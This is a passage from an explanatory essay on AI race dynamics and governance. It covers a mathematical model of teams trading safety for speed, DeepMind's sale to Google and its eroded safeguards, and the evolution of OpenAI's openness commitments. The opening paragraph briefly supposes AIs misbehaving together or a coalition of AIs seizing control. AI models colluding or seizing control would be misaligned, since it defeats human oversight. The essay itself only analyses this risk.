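Openness could even reduce the variety on which Altman's reply depends. Laboratories that share code will build similar systems, which may have the same flaw. This is a problem for Goertzel and Pitt, because the AIs in their society need to be similar to understand and trust one another and to detect misbehaviour, but too much similarity could lead them to misbehave together. Bostrom could imagine that having many AIs would help if different developers gave them different goals and no coalition was strong enough to seize control. He doubted that such a balance would last without a state powerful enough to enforce the law on all of them.

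### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a similar race mathematically before Alexander told his story of two doctors. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

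Each team's score is *c − s*, its capability minus its level of safety precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team's AI safer but also makes the team less likely to win.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if *µ* is 2, the range of possible skill is twice the most a team can gain that way.

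Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at *1 − e* and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for cases where nobody knows any team's capability, where each team knows only its own, and where everyone knows every team's.

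Take two teams with enmity of 1 and *µ* of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.4 and Team B has 1.2.

- With no information, neither team knows even its own capability. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut corners. Both stay at 1, Team A wins, and there is no risk of disaster.
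- With private information, each team's best choice is to set safety at half its own capability. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Team A chooses 0.7 and Team B chooses 0.6. Team A wins by 0.7 to 0.6, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster.
- With public information, Team B knows that it is only 0.2 behind. It gets nothing if Team A succeeds, so it prefers any chance of its own success, however small. If Team A chose a safety level of 0.5, Team B could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Team A is secure only at 0.2, where Team B could not beat it even by abandoning safety altogether. Team A wins with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

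Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous because the leader can see how small its lead is. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and the strongest team is seldom very weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even two excellent teams will take large risks if they are closely matched. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. In the model, it is always safest for teams to have no information about capabilities,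 including their own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' progress towards AI, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Leading companies now publish test results with each new model, so they are much closer to knowing each other's capabilities.

The model covers what teams know about each other's capabilities, which is different from sharing methods. Publishing methods would tend to shrink the leading team's advantage, and when capabilities are public, a narrower lead means less safety. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay, applies this to real laboratories, arguing that OpenAI's arrival gave DeepMind a close competitor and that OpenAI was making it easier for others to become close competitors by sharing its results. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries as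 a way to build trust and reduce enmity, and warn that secrecy can hinder agreements. In the two-team example, halving the enmity cuts the risk by nearly half.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages are not forecasts. The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified, since real teams might have only a vague idea of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or respond to one another step by step. Participants in the LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility of a government regulator, which the model lacks, and of safety measures that improve performance. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that teams judge their own risks correctly. A team that wrongly believed its AI was safe could cause a disaster even without pressure from rivals.

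### Short-run benefits and long-run risks

Bostrom agreed with the advocates of openness about the near future. Many people can use the same software or idea at once, so giving it away spreads the benefits at little cost. A rule forcing every company to share might reduce research by removing the profits that pay for it. But a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress, especially in basic research, and could recruit better people, because researchers like to build a reputation through publishing. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, for instance by reducing the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

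For the long run he separated two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the race closer, which makes the first problem harder. Suppose a finished AI needs another six months of work to make it safe. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would lose it. The size of the lead matters in the same way if a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

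As Musk hoped, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself, but it also means that any agreement has to include more parties. Bostrom thought that, on balance, a closer race would probably increase the risk to humanity's long-term survival.

He noted that the answer may be different for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Nearly 1 per cent of them die each year, so if superintelligence cured disease and ageing, developing it even slightly earlier could save many lives. Goertzel made the same point less solemnly in 2010, when he said that people who avoided building beneficial AGI for speculative reasons were killing his grandmother.

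Research done long before anyone can build superintelligence will probably have spread by then even if it is not published, so early openness may do little to make the final race closer. A laboratory could therefore publish its early work and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its early openness does not commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

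Bostrom's practical advice depended on what a laboratory was sharing. He favoured openness about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to race. Openness about capabilities would help the public prepare and help governments judge when to step in, but it increases the danger in the racing model. Viktoriya Krakovna also drew distinctions of this kind in *Clopen AI* (2016), asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She noted that even people who worked on AI safety disagreed, partly because many feared concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

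Bostrom was most confident about the benefits of sharing safety research. Safety is harder to test than performance, so developers can more easily fool themselves about it, which makes outside critics especially useful. He thought laboratories should share their safety methods as long as this did not reveal too much about how to build more capable systems. A year after his paper appeared in *Global Policy*, MIRI stopped publishing most of its safety research because it could not tell how much the work might reveal.

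## Why did DeepMind's founders sell to Google, and what became of their safeguards?

Bostrom's argument favoured a careful developer with a long lead. Before OpenAI existed, DeepMind perhaps came closest to fitting that description. By then its founders had sold it to Google, which earned most of its revenue from advertising, and had tried to attach conditions limiting what anyone, including Google, could do with its work.

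### A company instead of a university

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in September 2010. He had made video games, first at Lionhead Studios and then at his own company, before completing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. He was still working at a university when DeepMind began and, according to The Singju Post, left it for the company in 2011.

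The University of Cambridge quotes Hassabis as saying that the founders' plan was to solve artificial intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he called AI an engineering science, which combines creative and scientific work with very advanced engineering. DeepMind tested its early ideas on games.

Hassabis also brought a way of working from the games industry. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, calls it the "strike team" model, in which managers move researchers onto shared code and give them a defined result to reach. A head of department cannot easily do that to professors, who choose their own problems and need papers under their own names. That helps explain why a company suited the plan better than a university, even though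 DeepMind had nothing to sell.

### Why Google

By 2014 Hassabis could pay leading scientists but lacked Google's supercomputers and cloud infrastructure, according to Lessonist's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of the journalist's book. Google bought DeepMind that year for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Facebook had offered more, so the founders were not simply looking for the highest price. It is harder to tell whether Google's computers or its acceptance of their conditions mattered more to them.

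A company without products has to keep returning to investors to pay its scientists. Selling to Google also freed DeepMind's founders from raising funds, but it left them dependent on a single source of money. The Verge Today describes Google as still covering DeepMind's large losses in 2021. Richard Greenblatt's Lisp machine company had lost control to its investors gradually, as it needed more capital, whereas DeepMind's founders gave up ownership all at once and hoped that the terms of the sale would protect what they cared about.

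### The ethics board

The founders asked that nobody use DeepMind's work for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee its development of AI. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so he knows Hassabis's side of the story especially well.

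Accounts of what happened to the board do not quite match. According to Lessonist's summary of Olson, Google agreed to the board but soon abandoned the idea. But Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Both accounts can be true if Google dropped the original board and later used another.

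As reviewers, executives know the products and have the authority to stop a project, which outside advisers often lack. But the founders seem to have wanted reviewers who would overrule Google on profitable uses of AI, and executives are much less suited to that because Google employs them.

DeepMind also tried outside scrutiny on a smaller scale, with an Independent Review Panel for its health division. Another review of Mallaby's book, The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know what they are*, lists the panel among a series of failed experiments in governing AI.

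### The bid for independence

Hassabis spent years on a plan to break away from Google. Musk, who had once invested in DeepMind, was telling OpenAI's engineers that Hassabis was an evil genius who wanted to dominate the world. But Olson, summarising her own book in Next Big Idea Club's *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, describes him as not wanting Google to steer AGI.

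The founders proposed several structures, including a partial spinout and the legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to The Verge Today, which draws on Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, they did so because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

The structures would have given them different amounts of protection. Suppose Google wanted to sell a DeepMind system to an army and Hassabis objected.

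- While DeepMind is a wholly owned subsidiary, Google can overrule Hassabis or replace him.
- After a partial spinout, Google still owns some of the shares. Hassabis can hold out only if other shareholders control the board, or if DeepMind's contracts with Google forbid the sale.
- If DeepMind has a nonprofit's legal form, Google has no shares with which to appoint its directors, but can still refuse to provide money and computers.

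So even as a nonprofit, DeepMind would have been exposed unless Google had also promised long-term funding. Its founders had sold because they needed Google's computers, and they still needed them when they tried to leave. Mallaby also recounts that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind, hoping to beat Jim Simons, a mathematician who had made a fortune from computerised trading. Trading profits could in principle have given DeepMind an income independent of Google.

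Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff in late April 2021. The Verge Today describes this as Google rejecting a plea for more independence after years of negotiation. Olson's later summary adds that Google had once agreed to let DeepMind become something like a non-governmental organisation. If so, the founders had no way to hold Google to that agreement.

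Google had a reasonable case for refusing DeepMind independence. It had paid for DeepMind's research for seven years, and its shareholders could fairly ask why it should give up the results just as they became valuable. Independence would also not have removed the danger the founders described, because one organisation would still have controlled the technology, with a few directors in charge instead of a public company. Bill Hibbard had asked who would restrain Yudkowsky's institute if a small group there trusted itself with AGI, and DeepMind's founders would have faced the same question.

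### From research to products

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the LessWrong review, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, and OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut corners when they know a rival is close, but here a mistaken belief was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

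Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Mallaby concludes that the incentives to proceed gradually collapsed once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him "This is wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. He applied the strike-team method to the combined staff, and TBPN Digest credits it with helping Google's Gemini models outrank OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years. Google later moved the Gemini app team into his unit, which made him responsible for a consumer product as well as a laboratory. TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization* quotes a memo in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the move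 would improve feedback and get new models into the app faster.

When an interviewer asked him about the launch of ChatGPT and Google's "code red", he said that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer, done more work like AlphaFold, and maybe cured cancer.

AlphaFold is the best evidence for this view. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem structural biologists had failed to solve for fifty years. It won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and more than two million researchers have used it. DeepMind produced something of great public value without first selling a chatbot.

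But AlphaFold does one thing, and a general system might not deliver its benefits as neatly. If developers had kept general systems in the laboratory, a few companies would have decided in private what the public should eventually have, and outsiders would have had less chance to find faults while the systems were still fairly weak. Goertzel had wanted researchers to study early AIs in use for much the same reason. Hassabis also could not have set the pace alone. Google was funding his research, and if it had moved more slowly after ChatGPT's release, it would have left the market to OpenAI.

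He also failed to protect the AlphaFold work inside Google. Google recently disbanded the team, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Some members moved to other work and others left.

### What happened to the military condition

The merger made the founders' other condition, a ban on military use of DeepMind's work, matter more to Google's business. The ban had little effect on sales while DeepMind was working on game-playing programs and protein research. Once DeepMind was making Gemini, the ban would have kept every military from using Google's main AI product.

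Google itself made a wider pledge in 2018, after a backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. It promised in its public AI Principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

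More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, spent months arguing against the deal internally and resigned over it in June.

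OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. A defender of these deals can argue that an elected government, rather than a software company, should decide what its armed forces may lawfully do. The condition DeepMind's founders set when they sold would have ruled out even lawful military uses, but it did not stop the deal.

In May, staff in London sought a different kind of safeguard by starting a union drive, the first formal attempt to unionise at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should represent. A recognised union could negotiate over how staff are treated when they object to military work, but it would have less leverage than the founders had in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell.

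### From a CERN for AGI to a watchdog

Hassabis also hoped for an international research body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund jointly. Scientists from many countries would work there together on the most advanced AI. If the leading researchers worked in one place, they would not have to skip precautions to beat each other, as rival teams do in the racing model, and no company's shareholders would own the result.

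The comparison with physics leaves out some large difficulties. Companies already own most of the computers, models and expertise that such a body would need, and expect to make a great deal of money from them. States that share the results of particle collisions may be much less willing to share a technology with immediate military uses. If the body published as openly as academic physicists do, it would face Bostrom's objection that openness lets careless developers catch up, but if it kept its work secret, outsiders would have to trust it as they now have to trust Google. The Wire also counts this "dream" among the failed attempts at governance in Mallaby's book.

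In July 2026 Hassabis published a more modest plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), leading AI companies would pay for the body, independent technical experts would run it, and companies would submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of review. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

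Testing would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, and other countries would then need to agree on the most important points, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that Hassabis also wanted representatives of open-source AI on the board.

The new body would leave AGI development with competing companies and inspect what they make, whereas a CERN would have changed who builds it. Such a body is easier to set up, and Altman and Musk welcomed the idea, though neither committed to the details. Hassabis said that worries about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded him to publish his proposal.

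One worry is that companies would be paying their own examiner. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which according to The Decoder avoids the charge that large companies want rules to hold back small ones. The examiner's ability to stand up to the large companies would still depend on who appoints the experts and whether a company could withhold its money. Thirty days would be too short for a fault that takes six months to fix, unless the body used its power to slow everyone down. An American body could not impose a slowdown on Chinese developers, so the plan depends heavily on the international agreement.

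Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) quotes Hassabis complaining that humanity was not giving itself "the time and space" to get AGI right, a phrase he used about his own job three weeks later.

### August 2026

On 5 August Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

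*The next chapter of our AI momentum* gives the official explanation in memos from Pichai and Hassabis to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time and space to influence what came next. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements.

Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, gives a more personal account, based on two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said the change had been at least a year in the making and nobody had forced him out. He had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive rather than a scientist, and had been passing his duties to Kavukcuoglu.

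Several DeepMind engineers described it to Nolan as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which three engineers blamed on Google giving coding too little priority. In one week in June, Jumper had left for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, for OpenAI. One engineer said Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation. Another said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google's spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View, and said that Hassabis was often in the London office and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

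Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* places the change in the context of staff protests, low morale and delayed models, but does not establish that the Pentagon dispute played any part in his decision.

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. Reuters had earlier reported that Pichai was making Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, a role that answered directly to Pichai, and that Kavukcuoglu would move to California while still answering to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief. That arrangement is equally consistent with a founder handing over work he disliked and a parent company tightening its control.

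If the handover was at least a year in the making, it began before Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its rivals in late 2025, and before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed any deadline. In that case the delays cannot have started it, although they may have hastened it, as one of Nolan's engineers suspected. The only explanations of Hassabis's motives come from Hassabis himself, his employer and anonymous sources, and the engineers who saw the effects did not witness his conversations with Pichai.

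The change in authority is clearer than the motive. Under Pichai's memo, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the app, while Hassabis advises. One engineer called the loss of a separate chief executive a small step in a gradual trend.

On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. He said that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Google agreed to invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing, so it allowed Dean a degree of independence that it had refused DeepMind five years earlier. But Dean was starting a new company, and Gemini stayed with Google.

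## What did OpenAI's founders mean by "open"?

In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), suggested that YC begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

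*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and many later ones. OpenAI published some of the emails to defend itself against Musk, and others became public through his lawsuit, so they are not a neutral sample. But they record what the founders told one another years before they fell out.

### An "ongoing conversation"

By June Altman had planned a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. There would also be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what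 shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Before OpenAI had a name, its founders meant to spread the benefits of general AI to everyone and to let a handful of people choose how much of the work to release.

They also had two goals that were hard to combine. Altman hoped to reach general AI before Google and to keep any one company from controlling it. Open-sourcing the technology would help prevent that control, as Fortune (2025) explains, because no company can monopolise what everyone already has. But it would not help OpenAI get there first, since Google had far more money than a new nonprofit and could read anything the nonprofit published.

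In November, three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts refer to this rule. Musk objected to the laboratory's ties to YC and to paying staff partly in YC stock, but not to the consent rule. So the founders were already planning for results they might not share.

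The rule may never have taken effect in that form. OpenAI attached its bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general, and their table of contents lists no section on releasing dangerous technology. The board could still have blocked a release, since the bylaws put all the organisation's activities under its direction, but a specific rule would have required researchers to ask first.

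### The launch

Greg Brockman drafted the announcement. He wanted it mainly to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, and also to present OpenAI as a neutral group that would shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk wanted the general public on their side too. He also told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On 8 December he reminded Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

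Musk's draft of the opening that day committed OpenAI to disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible, and Altman kept the phrase when he revised it. The statement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December omitted it. The founders wrote instead that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which describes a good outcome without saying that OpenAI will share anything. They would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. They did not use the words "open source". They also did not promise to make everything they developed available to everyone, although Scott Alexander understood the project that way when he criticised it the following week.

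Three days earlier, they had used the words "open source" in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a corporation and sets out its purpose. The certificate lists funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and adds that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This commits the corporation to try, but nobody defined when it would be "applicable".

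GOOD magazine passed on a simpler message, telling readers that OpenAI's "open-source, public-domain nature" was just as important as its nonprofit status.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. The writer had noticed Musk, Altman and their colleagues praising the open-sourcing of AI in many interviews. He presumed Musk realised that this would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious ones and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

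For years the public could read this email only with the sender's name blacked out. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the version from the court case, in which the warning is signed by Demis Hassabis, who headed the laboratory that OpenAI existed to rival.

Hassabis had a stake in how open OpenAI was. On the day of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's whole staff "massive counteroffers", and a less open OpenAI would have been less attractive to those staff. But DeepMind could also have learned from whatever OpenAI published, so Hassabis had reasons to favour openness as well as to oppose it. Alexander, who did not run a laboratory, had made the same argument as Hassabis.

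Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He restated, without disputing, Alexander's argument that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware. He wrote that it would make sense to start being less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term.

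Five minutes later Musk replied, "Yup."

The plan had the weakness that Nick Bostrom saw in early openness, which is that it does not commit a laboratory to staying open later. Sutskever did not say how close OpenAI should be to building AI before it became less open, or who would decide. The "fruits" could mean the AI itself, a free chatbot or just cheaper medicine.

Musk's one-word reply also shows only that he accepted withholding the science because somebody might misuse it, which was the only reason Sutskever gave. Nobody had asked him whether OpenAI could withhold the science in order to sell it.

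### DeepMind and the price of researchers

What Sutskever told Musk that February makes recruitment look like a stronger reason to share everything, even if sharing might be dangerous. He wrote that they could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas. Powerful ideas came from top people, he said, and massive computing clusters mattered less, though they were well worth having.

On that view, the laboratory with the best researchers would win, and OpenAI could not easily outbid its rivals for them. Brockman was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate was already earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and one of OpenAI's founding researchers had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million there. OpenAI needed to offer such people something besides money, and researchers cared about being able to publish. But if every laboratory was short of ideas,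 publishing them would help DeepMind more than anything else OpenAI could share.

Musk was frightened of DeepMind. In the same month he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought there was probably more than a 10 per cent chance that it would create a "deep mind" within two or three years. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes his testimony that hiring Sutskever away from Google had ended his friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk told his former colleagues, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis."

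In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote that Musk's colleagues shared his worry about Hassabis creating "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever could accept closed science, but he argued that this worry made it a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

### What Brockman told *Wired*

In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and he cleared his answer with Musk, who replied, "Sounds good." Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed giving away its research was best in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that in every case OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research".

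Brockman's position was the same as Sutskever's, without the remark about recruitment. He also put it more mildly, describing as a possibility something Sutskever had said would make sense. Still, he was willing to tell a journalist that OpenAI might not always publish.

The fact-checker also asked whether OpenAI thought humanity's best protection against a malicious AI was to get the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman did not claim to have all the answers, but he gave a cautious version of Altman's public argument that many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check.

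His two replies are hard to reconcile. If people are to use AI to keep one another in check, they need capable AIs that they control themselves. Sharing the benefits of research with them does not provide that, and neither does hosted access, which the company can withdraw.

### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI was much less guarded in its application to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption that September. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application, in which OpenAI wrote that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". It said it would release its results on its website and share its software under open-source licences. It did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", and it intended to make its research freely available to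 the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis". It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, which is compatible with open-source licences but left it free to license later work differently.

OpenAI applied to the IRS eight months after Sutskever's email, but the passages Associated Press quotes from the application include no caveat like Brockman's about dangerous technology. A lawyer who advises nonprofits told Associated Press that an organisation may change its plans after applying as long as it reports the change on its annual tax returns, which OpenAI did. So the application is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted the IRS to believe in 2016 than of a permanent duty.

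In its California registration of August 2017, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". A laboratory can be open in this sense by disclosing what it is doing and what its systems can do, without publishing its methods or code.

### The Charter

Musk left in February 2018. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, later testified that he had challenged Musk at a staff meeting about the departure. Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared that somebody else would get it and do the wrong thing, and Achiam thought such a race was reckless. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

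OpenAI published its Charter in April, according to the software developer Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI told the public roughly what Sutskever had told his colleagues two years before: it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more of its work on safety, policy and standards as it published less, which was close to Bostrom's advice. The words "open source" do not appear in the Charter either.

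In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival that drops out makes the leader safer. This would not work if the rival dropped out only for leaders it approved of, and OpenAI reserved the right to decide who counted as value-aligned. In 2018 DeepMind was the laboratory most likely to get close to general intelligence, but OpenAI's founders suspected it of heading for dictatorship, so it is hard to imagine them deciding that it was value-aligned.

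The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), by lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, treats the promise to stop competing as one of six safeguards in OpenAI's original structure. At the time, OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the promise after its planned reorganisation. A year later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not repeat the promise.

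### The change to the certificate

OpenAI later removed the open-source wording from its certificate. KTVU's report of the closing arguments gives the date as 2022 and attributes it to Altman. But the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California to intervene, quotes a 2020 amended certificate that no longer has it. A footnote to *Not for Private Gain* dates that certificate to 23 April 2020. In the new version, the corporation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it "will seek to distribute" the resulting technology for the public benefit when applicable.

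In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3. It had dropped its commitment to try to open-source its technology five months earlier, more than two years before ChatGPT made the company widely known.

The *Petition* argues that OpenAI made the change to maximise profits, though it grants that there is reason to worry about open-source AI. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. According to KTVU, Altman said the reason was that OpenAI did not want to accelerate its competitors' progress. A laboratory could say that because it feared a race or because it wanted customers. Under the old wording, the board could already keep a dangerous model closed by deciding that open-sourcing it was not "applicable", so safety alone did not require an amendment. But the board rewrote the whole statement of purpose to match the mission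 in the Charter, and it may have dropped the open-source phrase simply as part of that rewrite.

The clause restricted OpenAI's directors, but they could also vote to change it. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors were the corporation's only members, so they held the members' vote on any amendment to the certificate. Musk was no longer a director.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that in 2015 the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The aim of benefiting humanity does date from the launch, but OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation mentions open source and not AGI.

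### Was there a promise?

Musk said he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The judge found the evidence unclear but let the case go to trial, where the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. His former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations.

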